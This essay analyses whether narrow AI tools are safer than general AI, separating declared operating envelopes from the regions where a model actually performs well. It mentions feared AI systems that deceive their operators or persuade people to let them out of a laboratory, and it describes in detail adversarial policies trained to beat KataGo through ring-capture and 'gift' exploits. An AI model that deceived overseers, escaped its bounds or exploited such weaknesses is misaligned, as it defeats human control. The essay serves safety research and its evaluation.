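# Are narrow AI tools safer than general AI if we cannot tell where they work?

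## Narrow tools, operating envelopes and competence regions

A narrow tool is an AI system trained and deployed for one bounded kind of task, however well it performs that task. Examples include a chess program that beats every human player and a program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays. A general AI system performs many unrelated kinds of task, including ones that nobody specifically built it for. Familiar examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots, which draft contracts, write software and translate poetry.

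Some people who worry about general AI would prefer narrow tools. One of their arguments is that a narrow tool has a known scope, so engineers can list and contain its risks. But people use "scope" to mean both the conditions under which a maker declares a tool fit for use and the inputs on which the tool gives correct answers. These can differ, and much of the argument depends on whether they do.

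A hypothetical tool flags chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and its maker declares it fit for "adults, frontal view, hospital scanners". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, clears real products in almost the same words. Its clearance of qXR-LN, which marks possible lung nodules, covers frontal chest images of adults from digital radiographic systems. The FDA (2026) cleared CXRDetectAI, which flags collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, for adults and frontal views, with images arriving from the hospital's own picture archive.

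Where failures can injure people, engineers usually have to defend a system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that engineers work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, derive requirements for that component, and collect evidence that it meets them in the specified environment. The safety case must be approved before deployment and maintained afterwards. Hodge and colleagues note that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside the conditions of the stated use.

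### Two sets of inputs

Write x for a single input, here one X-ray image together with its record of age, view and machine. The operating envelope, meaning the conditions under which the maker declares the tool fit for use, is then a set of inputs:

E = {x : the describable attributes of x lie in the permitted set}

A hospital clerk could check all three attributes in the example without knowing anything about neural networks. Software can do this too. SmartChest, a French product that the FDA cleared in 2024, returns "NOT PROCESSED" when it receives a side view or an image from a patient of an excluded age.

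The competence region is a different set:

C = {x : expected error at x is at most t}

Here t is a limit that the parties agree on in advance, say 5%. "Expected error at x" means the average error over all the patients who could have produced that image. An average is needed because an image does not always determine the diagnosis. Two patients can have practically identical X-rays when only one of them has a small collapse, so any fixed answer will be wrong for one of them.

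When the input does determine the correct answer, the tool is either right or wrong at x, and the definition reduces to one in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), which defines the "scope" of a network f as the set {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω is an oracle that returns the correct answer. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) uses "competence region" for a set that is easier to compute, the inputs whose score on a proxy for error falls below a threshold. One such proxy is the distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. The paper uses a proxy because developers do not have data from a new domain during training. In what follows, C always refers to the true error, whether or not anyone can measure it.

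### The four areas

Any input is inside or outside E, and inside or outside C, which leaves four possibilities.

| | Error within the limit (in C) | Error above the limit (outside C) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the envelope (in E)** | Used and competent | Used but incompetent: the failure region, E minus C |
| **Outside the envelope** | Competent but excluded | Excluded and incompetent |

A sharp frontal image of an adult standing up straight probably lies in both sets. The tool is useful for images like this one, but it still gets some of them wrong, at a rate everyone accepted when they chose t.

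Suppose the network was trained mostly on images of patients who could stand, and it does badly on the frontal images that hospital staff take at the bedside of patients lying down. A bedside image of an adult still meets every declared condition, because it is frontal and comes from a hospital scanner. The tool fails to flag a collapsed lung, and the staff have no stated reason to doubt the result. This image is in the failure region. Inputs in this region cause the accidents that happen when people use a tool exactly as its maker instructed. How bad the accident is depends on the effect bound, which is the limit on what a system can change in the world whatever it outputs.

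Exclusion can also go too far, keeping out patients whom a tool would probably read well. The FDA's document on SmartChest classes people aged 18 to 21 as "transitional adolescents", whom doctors treat like adults, and only those aged 22 and over as adults. The maker of CXRDetectAI tested its product on patients aged 22 and over. But lungs don't change abruptly at 22, and a tool that reads adults well would very likely read many 17-year-olds well. If excluded, they lose a faster reading but still get ordinary care.

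That leaves the images that the envelope excludes and the tool would get wrong, such as an infant's X-ray or a side view. Excluding them loses no correct results and prevents errors, as long as people respect the exclusion. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), on components that learn from data, calls it "hard or even impossible" to assure that a component only ever runs within its intended scope. Its example is a vehicle component meant for Germany. If half of all out-of-scope use comes from cars that have left the country, and a location check catches 99% of those, the check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use overall. The rest still reaches the component and can cause accidents, but somebody had at least marked those uses as out of scope in advance, which nobody had done for the bedside image.

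### How often each area comes up

A tiny failure region that many intensive care patients enter every night does more harm than a large one that no patient ever enters. So in addition to the four areas, we need to know the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use.

Suppose the X-ray tool errs on 1% of standing images and 41% of bedside images, and bedside images make up 5% of the hospital's work. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 41% = 3%. If the limit t is 5%, the tool as a whole is within it, even though one image in twenty falls in the failure region. If the hospital then opens an intensive care unit and the bedside share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 41% = 9%, although neither the network nor the envelope has changed.

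The hospital case is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a tool was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues describe the most common kind, covariate shift, in which the frequency of the inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. Their example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. Under a pure covariate shift, the competence region stays the same, but the share of inputs that fall inside it can change. Müller and colleagues give the step "from one hospital to the next" as a typical mild case. SmartChest faced a larger shift when its maker trained it on 9,560 images from four French institutions and tested it on 300 cases from several US states, where it detected 92.7% of collapsed lungs. That result is evidence about one particular shift, and a third country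 or a new type of scanner would be another.

Test results also depend on the profile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the deployment distribution defines the population to which an evaluation claim applies, so a statement of the domain is "part of the claim itself". The maker of CXRDetectAI tested it on 839 radiographs, of which 190, or about 23%, showed a collapsed lung. The share was about 7% in SmartChest's training images, which came from an unfiltered stream of exams. Enriching a test set this way is sensible, because a test with few collapsed lungs would be a poor measure of how well a tool finds them. CXRDetectAI caught 97.4% of the 190 and missed five. A hospital cannot tell from the percentage alone whether those five were scattered at random or had something in common that half of its own patients share.

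### Envelopes in driving and aviation

Vehicle engineers describe operating envelopes in much more detail than short medical labels do, and call them operational design domains. J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International, defines the term as the operating conditions for which designers built a driving system, including weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic.

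Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts this into logic. The starting point is a list of attributes of the vehicle's surroundings and operation, each with its possible values. A statement compares one attribute with one value, and a specification joins statements together. Shakeri's example has three:

- road type = motorway
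- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The operational design domain is every combination of attribute values that makes all three statements true. Monitoring it means checking those statements against current sensor readings. Shakeri describes the domain as the region where engineers designed the vehicle to operate safely, but the formula does not include the vehicle's driving performance. A car that brakes late under low sun is therefore still inside its domain on a sunny evening if it is on a motorway, below 60 km/h and clear of pedestrians.

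Low sun is permitted under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, which allows all values of any attribute the specification leaves out. Stricter conventions are possible, but under this one "adults, frontal view, hospital scanners" permits every posture, every body size and every arrangement of tubes across the chest, even if the maker never considered them.

Engineers elsewhere write envelopes in the same way. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one for a model that inspects welds from photographs. It limits image brightness to set bounds, rotation to between −30° and +30°, and the shift of the piece to 5 millimetres. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give an envelope for a model that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. It requires distinctive runway markings,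 a single runway in range, an unobstructed view and clear daylight, and sets numerical limits on the aircraft's position and tilt. The researchers found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in a public training set, about 64%, were within the position and tilt limits.

An aircraft is a product with many layers, and the learned model is a small part near the bottom. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate domain for each layer, a distinction that tends to get blurred with road vehicles and X-ray labels. The operational domain of the whole product covers all the foreseeable conditions in which it has to do its job. Engineers allocate part of that domain to the "ML constituent", which is the model and the software around it, and part of the constituent's domain to the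 model itself.

Their example is a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft may fly. Suppose a learned component helps only during takeoff. Its package is given a domain of Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few recorded takeoffs from below sea level to train on, so the engineers start the model's own domain at 0 feet and expect the surrounding software to keep it from being used for lower takeoffs. Then heavy cargo aircraft turn out to exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so the actual operating domain is wider than the specified one. All of these boundaries are still declarations. The engineers set the sea-level limit because they suspected the model would be weak below it, but they based that limit on how much data they had and did not measure the model's error on either side.

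Kaakai and colleagues also use the term "Novelty" for data that pass every declared test but should have failed one, and they trace such data to a missing parameter. In the takeoff example, the engineers specified altitude and airspeed but left out air temperature. On a hot day, the model receives an ordinary combination, Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, but gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225. A monitor may not catch this in operation, because if the engineers had known which feature to watch, they would have put it in the specification. The bedside X-ray is the same kind of case, with posture as the missing parameter.

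### A declaration and a fact

Failure regions can also arise when the specification isn't missing any parameters. Hodge and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, using a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare sign may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. Another sign may appear often enough, but the model still doesn't learn it because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score. Both signs are European, so both are inside the envelope.

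An operating envelope is chosen and written down by people, who can later amend it. A competence region is a property of one trained model that exists once training stops, but nobody has written it down. Dario and colleagues call their version of it "purely theoretical", since drawing it would require the true answer and the model's answer for every possible input. In driving, nobody can even list every conceivable situation, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

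The two sets need not have similar shapes. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports that most work on operational design domains represents the domain as a region, sometimes flat-sided, in a space with one dimension per attribute. Training does nothing to align a network's errors with the boundaries of that region. Dario and colleagues also observe that in most cases engineers train a network because they could not fully specify the operating domain and had to use examples instead.

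The region where a tool works can also change while the declaration stays the same. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* points out that a network with a different architecture or different weights will likely have a different scope. The FDA (2026) cleared qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray reader "indicated for adults only", and approved a plan that lets the maker carry out certain changes without a new premarket notification. If one of those changes retrains the network, the label will still read "adults only", but the competence region will no longer be the one the maker tested.

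## The argument that a known scope makes narrow tools safer

People have argued for narrow or tool-like AI in essays and technical reports since at least 2012. The part of their case that concerns scope comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers know the scope of a narrow tool.
2. When engineers know a system's scope, they can list its hazards and confine its use.
3. Nobody knows the scope of a general AI system.
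4. So engineers can make a stronger safety case for a narrow tool than for a general system.

No single author makes this argument in these words, and some well-known defenders of "tool AI" don't require their tools to be narrow.

### Who makes the argument

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in 2012. His post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticised a research organisation that was preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The institute assumed that an AGI would be an agent, acting in the world to achieve its goals. Karnofsky thought Google Maps was a better model. It scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. A tool of this kind calculates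 which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed data set, and summarises the result for a person, whereas an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

This definition does not limit the range of questions, and Karnofsky wrote explicitly of a "tool-AGI". He thought it would be safer because a person decides what to do with the answer and because the program has no reason to trick that person. He acknowledged that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

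Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, comes closer to an argument about scope. He describes a future in which many separate AI services do the work that others expect from one all-purpose agent. Each service delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. Abilities that a task doesn't need use up computing power, so developers who optimise for the task and for efficiency will tend to remove them. Drexler compares such a service to a racing car, which can't carry a load of passengers. He says that an efficient translation program will never plan a vehicle's path. Together, the services could still cover every kind of task, including developing new services.

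His earlier report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), explains how developers might build such specialists. They would shrink a powerful learning system to the most compact version that can still learn, which leaves it with almost no knowledge of the world. They would then teach it one field from material they had audited, and give it a fixed interface limited to, for example, mathematical expressions. They could also reset it before each task so that it never accumulates information. Drexler admits that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much such a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world. He also says these techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities.

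In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) proposes a national strategy centred on tool AI, which he defines as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He includes self-driving cars and today's military AI. Companies could sell any tool that meets national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft. He notes that these standards are quantitative for very dangerous products, and by his figures jet engines fail less than once in a million hours. Developers of AGI would have to give similar quantitative guarantees before deploying it.

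Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to prevent systems that have all three. Tool AI covers systems that lack at least one of these properties. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, his examples of the least worrying systems include AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go and is capable but narrow and easy to control, and a small language model, which is general but not very capable. He would also allow smart, general "oracles" that answer questions without acting, though he expects any system with two of the three properties to need major efforts to manage.

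*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post by Mateusz from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, makes the most detailed attempt to define a limit. A Bounded AI can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and subject to constraints. Its developers make it strong in the abilities its work requires and keep it weak in those that would make it dangerous. For example, an AI laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs would understand the chemical literature but be bad at modelling human psychology, so that it couldn't persuade people to let it out of the laboratory. Mateusz gives AlphaFold, which could remove bottlenecks in biological research, as an existing example.

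These authors disagree about how narrow a tool has to be, and Karnofsky thinks it needn't be narrow. But they all want to limit what the system does to the world, and most of their arguments are about that limit. They spend much less time on how often a tool gives the right answer.

### Three meanings of scope

The X-ray tool's scope might mean the task its maker built it for, which is finding collapsed lungs in frontal images of adults. The maker knows this scope because it chose the task.

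"Scope" might also mean the harm a tool can do to patients, which depends on how the hospital uses it. If the tool's output only changes the order in which radiologists read the day's images, the worst it can do to a patient is delay a reading until the end of the queue. If another hospital lets the same network, doing the same task, remove images from the queue when it finds nothing wrong, the worst outcome is a patient with a collapsed lung whose X-ray no doctor ever looks at.

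An effect bound puts a ceiling on this kind of harm. Write h(x, y) for the harm that follows when a system receives input x and produces output y. The number B is an effect bound if

h(x, y) ≤ B for every input x and every output y.

The inequality has to hold for every output, including absurd ones. Engineers can therefore often establish it without understanding the network, by examining the capabilities of whatever receives the output. They might check that a motor cannot exceed a certain force or that a program has no permission to delete files. The ceiling applies to a single use, so a hospital that uses the tool on 50,000 images a year could still have up to 50,000 delays.

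The remaining meaning of "scope" is competence, the region C where the tool's error is acceptably low. Nobody can determine C from the maker's label or the tool's wiring.

Drexler's report comes closest to arguing that engineers know a narrow system's competence. He writes that the scope of a system's competencies can be "fuzzy, yet bounded". He argues that information absent from a system's inputs in both training and use will also be absent from its outputs, and that the system will reliably lack abilities far from its task. This is a persuasive argument that a system's abilities have an upper limit. A translation program that has never received any data about roads won't steer a car. But a user who wants to rely on the program also needs to know which sentences it will mistranslate, and the argument doesn't help with that.

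A failure that suggests developers can limit an AI's abilities can also show that users don't know where it works. Mateusz points to surprising failures in the general models of early 2025 as a reason to hope that developers can keep AI bounded. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) optimally, even after someone taught it the game in the conversation. If a model can have one ability without the other, a developer may be able to build that separation in deliberately. But the same failure is a problem for anyone relying on o1, because few people would have predicted it.

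### Testing the premises

The argument comes out differently under each meaning.

| | Scope as task | Scope as effects | Scope as competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Engineers know a narrow tool's scope** | True, because the maker chose the task | True if someone has limited what the output can reach | Unsupported |
| **2. Knowing the scope lets them list hazards and confine use** | Partly: they can name the kinds of error | True for the worst case | True, if they had the knowledge |
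| **3. Nobody knows a general system's scope** | True, because it has no fixed list of tasks | Depends on what the system can reach | Plausible, but equally so for narrow tools |
| **4. The narrow tool has a stronger safety case** | Only a little stronger | Stronger if its effect bound is lower | Doesn't follow |

Knowing a tool's task does help identify hazards. An engineer who knows that a tool looks for collapsed lungs can see that it might miss one or report one that isn't there, and can work out how each mistake would affect the patient. Nobody could draw up such a short list for a chatbot that also writes contracts and software. But the engineer still doesn't know which patients the tool will fail on, and so can't keep those patients away from it. Restricting the tool to its task doesn't exclude them, because they are among the patients it is meant to check.

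When "scope" means effects, narrow and general AI differ less sharply. A general system that can only return a number between 1 and 10 to a program that sorts holiday photographs has a low bound on its effects, however capable it is, while a narrow system that controls the valves of a chemical plant has a high one. General systems are probably harder to bound in practice, because people want to use them for many things and because free text can persuade a reader to do almost anything. These are reasons to expect a higher bound on a typical general system, but they don't show that a narrow system has a low one.

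Aguirre's reason for distrusting powerful AI also raises a problem for the premise that general systems are less predictable. He explains that AI systems learn to achieve goals without anyone telling them how, which makes them "inherently unpredictable". This applies to AlphaGo as well as to a chatbot, since both learned what they do. We would therefore need evidence beyond the way they learn to tell whether general systems are less predictable.

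The conclusion about safety cases follows only if "scope" means the same thing throughout the argument. The usual mistake is to show that engineers know a narrow tool's task, which nobody disputes, and then conclude that they know where the tool works.

A simple inequality shows which kind of knowledge matters when. Let p be the probability that the system errs on a given use, and suppose that only errors cause harm. Then

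expected harm per use ≤ p × B.

If the effect bound B is small, an operator can know almost nothing about p and still be sure that nothing terrible will happen. If B is enormous, safety depends on p, which in turn depends on the competence region and the operational profile. An argument that narrow AI won't cause a catastrophe therefore needs an effect bound. But that bound does very little to show that a tool is reliable in the sense a doctor or a pilot would care about, since a tool that can never hurt anybody could still be wrong half the time and not be much use. Showing reliability requires knowing where the tool is competent.

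Aguirre grants part of this. He says that narrow systems, because they are narrow, may have weaknesses in edge cases or weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. He also wants the developers of autonomous systems to guarantee limits on what those systems can do. Each guarantee should give the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. He hopes that mathematical proof will supply the reason, such as a proof that a human can shut the program down. People can already prove simple properties of short programs.

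A proof that the off switch works would establish a fact about the tool's effects. Proving that the tool reads bedside X-rays correctly would be much harder, because a proof needs an exact statement of the property, and nobody can define mathematically what a collapsed lung looks like in every patient. Evidence for an error rate has to come from testing, and a hospital's mix of patients can change after the test.

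### Stopping a system in time

Operators may not be certain of B, or may be unable to make it small, so Mateusz wants them to be able to interrupt a system before its effects get out of hand. Mateusz describes each system by answering four questions. The first two are how tightly the system's effects inside its domain are bounded and how easily people can interrupt them. The other two are the same questions about effects outside the domain.

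For the drug-finding assistant, a harmful effect inside the domain would be a chemical reaction that damages the equipment. A trustworthy outside party, either a person or a non-AI program, must approve every experiment before the assistant runs it, and so has a chance to prevent the reaction. The danger outside the domain is a drug that proves disastrous for patients. Long trials on animals and people before the drug is sold give doctors time to notice the harm.

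A system counts as a Bounded AI if these four answers are enough to infer that deploying it won't cause unacceptable damage. Mateusz asks for tighter bounds outside the domain, since operators usually have less control there. Operators need to be more confident that they can interrupt the possible effects when those effects are larger or more uncertain.

Filling in the answers takes a good understanding of the domain. Mateusz accepts that this rules out domains that could cause great damage and that people still understand very poorly, such as automating AI safety research. Bounded systems might still take over parts of that research whose results people can reliably check.

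A domain can also be dangerous when people understand it fairly well. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that would bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. The post lists self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy. It doesn't list surgery, but it describes an AI surgeon that would first test its plan on a digital model of the patient's body, and would hand over to a human surgeon when uncertainty is high and a mistake could be disastrous. The handover only helps if the system is uncertain in the cases where it is likely to be wrong, so a measure meant to limit effects still depends on the system's competence.

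### Go and missile warning

A Go program is among the most favourable examples for the argument that narrow tools are safer. It does one thing, the rules of the game are complete, and its output is a point on a board. It may well fail in positions where nobody expects it to, and researchers have looked for such positions with some success, but a mistake usually does no more harm than losing a game. That harm is limited by the circumstances in which people play, not by the program. If someone bets ten million dollars on the result, one bad move can do ten million dollars more harm, even though the program is just as narrow.

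A hypothetical classifier could read satellite data and report only whether a missile attack has begun. It is arguably narrower than the Go program, which has to choose among hundreds of points, since its only outputs are yes and no. Its hazards are easy to list: it might miss an attack, or it might report one that isn't happening. The premises about knowing the task and listing the hazards both hold, but a false report could still start a nuclear war.

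Mateusz's four questions bring out the difference, if we suppose that commanders are prepared to act on the classifier's alarm.

| | Go program | Missile-warning classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst effect inside the domain** | A lost game | A false alarm or a missed attack |
| **Can people interrupt it there?** | Yes, between moves | Only if someone checks another source within minutes |
| **Worst effect outside the domain** | None, in an ordinary game | A nuclear war |
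| **Can people interrupt it there?** | Nothing to interrupt | No, once the missiles have left |

With B this large, p has to be extremely small. Suppose the classifier checks the sky once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and raises a false alarm once in every ten million checks. That error rate would be excellent for a Go program, but the warning system would produce a false alarm about every 19 years. This figure assumes the engineers have estimated the rate correctly. They could test the classifier on quiet skies and ordinary missile launches, but nobody has sensor records of a real nuclear attack. They also can't keep unfamiliar inputs away from it, because nobody controls what the satellites detect.

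The harm a classifier can do depends heavily on where its output goes, so a narrow task does not by itself limit that harm. The same classifier could send its answer straight to a launch system, to an officer who also has radar data, or to an archive that historians will study next year. In the archive, the worst an error could do is cause a mistake in a history book. All three versions have the same task and make the same errors on the same inputs, so neither the narrowness of the task nor the quality of the network can explain why the archive version is harmless.

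Narrowness protects against disasters that require a skilled system. Many people who fear general AI are thinking of a system that makes plans, deceives its operators and takes control of resources. A missile classifier can't do any of that, and Drexler's point about absent abilities is a good reason to be confident of it. But the classifier could still cause a disaster through a false alarm, which only requires it to give the wrong one of two answers when people are ready to believe it.

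Karnofsky's and Tegmark's definitions treat this example differently. If the classifier only shows its result to an officer, it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and he is right that it has no reason to trick anyone, so a false alarm would be a mistake rather than a deception. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because military leaders don't want to lose control of their technology, and in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, of which he is president, he lists defence among the things that tool AI should strengthen. During a false alarm, however, the leaders still control the classifier. They could switch it off at any time, but they may still act on its false result. Tegmark's demand for measured failure rates does more to address this danger than his definition does.

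Aguirre is more cautious about this use. He wrote in 2025 that if governments are going to build AI into weapons and command-and-control systems, it has to be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not". He was writing about AI in general and made no exception for narrow systems. Under Mateusz's definition, missile warning would be an extreme case of a high-risk domain. Commanders respond quickly to an alarm, which makes it useful but also makes a false alarm dangerous.

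### Whether a tool stays a tool

A limit on what a system can affect lasts only until someone connects it to something new, and there are commercial reasons to do so. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI limited to computation, with humans approving every action, will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AI that acts on its own, so owners will be tempted to turn tools into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that AI companies encourage this because their users want it.

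Karnofsky had already heard a version of this objection, in which rival teams build agents to gain power quickly. He replied that such people would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that security measures should stop them from launching unsafe agents. That is a proposal for what to do if the objection is right, but it doesn't make building agents any less tempting.

Drexler argues that the temptation is weaker than it looks. He accepts that people will hand tactical control to AI because markets and battlefields reward fast reactions. But he thinks they have little to gain by giving up control of strategic decisions, because more is at stake, speed matters less, and humans have time to evaluate advice. This seems reasonable for a company deciding whether to build a factory. It fits missile warning badly, because the stakes there are as high as they can be and commanders have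 only minutes. The pressure to remove the officer from the loop would be strongest where doing so would most raise the effect bound.

Mateusz's answer is to give people much of what they want from agents. A Bounded AI can act on its own, but only within its domain, so its owners have less to gain by breaking the rules. Mateusz claims that this greatly reduces the problem, but not that it removes it.

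Tegmark and Aguirre would rely on the law. Aguirre proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and would protect developers of more limited systems from that liability. This would give companies a reason to keep their products narrow, but less reason to keep a narrow product's effects small. If a company let a narrow warning tool act without human approval, the tool would become more autonomous but no more general, so strict liability would still not apply. The tool would instead fall under the "proportionate oversight" that Aguirre proposes for specialised systems, and regulators would have to judge it by what its actions could cause.

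## Evidence that a tool's real competence region is hard to see

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its average error on a set of examples. This favors any feature that predicts the answer, including features no doctor would accept as evidence. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and shows up clearly on an X-ray. If the hypothetical X-ray tool learned from many such images, it could score well by detecting the tube. It would then do badly on untreated patients, who need it most.

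An engineer who thinks of chest drains can check whether the network relies on them. But a network combines thousands of features, and people have no words for most of them. One might be a mixture of contrast, texture and spacing that happened to separate the training images well. The competence region ends where such features stop predicting the answer, so its boundary need not match an operating envelope written in words like "adult" and "frontal".

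### How an average hides a failure region

Suppose a tool is 99.9% accurate on 98% of its cases and 55% accurate on the other 2%. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 99.9% + 0.02 × 55% = 99.0%.

If the tool answers a yes-or-no question, 55% accuracy on the bad 2% of cases is hardly better than tossing a coin. In 10,000 cases, the tool gets 90 of the 200 in that group wrong and only about 10 of the other 9,800, so about 90% of its errors come from 2% of the cases.

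A maker who knew what the 200 cases had in common could exclude them and cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. The usual way to look for such a pattern is to report accuracy separately by age, sex and type of scanner. This works if the bad cases are concentrated in one of those groups. If they are spread evenly, the tool scores 99.0% in every group, which looks like evidence that it works everywhere.

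Reading the individual mistakes may not help much either. In a test of 500 cases, the tool would make about five mistakes, four or five of them in the bad 2%. A reviewer would have to guess from those few images which of their many shared properties caused the errors.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

The intended operating range of a Go program is clear, because the rules settle which positions are legal and the program ought to handle all of them. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all of its "liberties", the empty points next to it.

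KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search then tries out the promising moves before the program chooses one. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. The first took 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the attacker. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games.

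The researchers repeated the process against the repaired KataGo. The new attacker began as a random network and trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could do this for any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. The researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo, then moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

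Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

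The adversary lets KataGo surround some of the adversary's stones with a chain that closes into a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

People can beat KataGo this way too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained on either program. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019,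 and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

### Why a ring causes trouble

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the chain of stones, adding each new liberty. This gives the right answer if the chain has branches but no loops. If the chain closes into a ring, the totals can travel round it and include the same liberties two or three times. The network would then treat a ring that is about to be captured as safe.

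Wu had some evidence for this explanation. When he edited a position to break the ring without changing the rest of the fight, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. He also estimated that large rings of the dangerous kind probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that ignores rings would therefore almost always work, and training would do very little to replace it with a more complicated one. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

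Later experiments, described next, count against the part about convolution, but the part about rare examples has held up better. KataGo's weakness is a good example of a boundary that nobody would have written into an envelope. Go players had words for rings of stones, but they had no reason to expect a program stronger than any human to have difficulty with them.

### Three attempts to repair it

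Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and trained new attackers that beat all of them.

Wu had tried the simplest defence, beginning a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions that already contained the dangerous rings. He started in December 2022 with 0.08% of games. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues then retrained an attacker that beat the strongest network from December 2023 in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to take one back but can't, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training in February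 2024, but the researchers trained another attacker, which made a larger ring and beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

For their second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and retraining the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final network lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker, retrained against that final network, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

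The third defence tested Wu's idea about convolution. The researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, which lets every point on the board exchange information with every other point in a single layer. They trained it from scratch on its own games, and it won two out of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attack, even at 65,536 visits, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play training, because a program that plays only against itself gets little practice in positions that its own play doesn't produce.

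| Network under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
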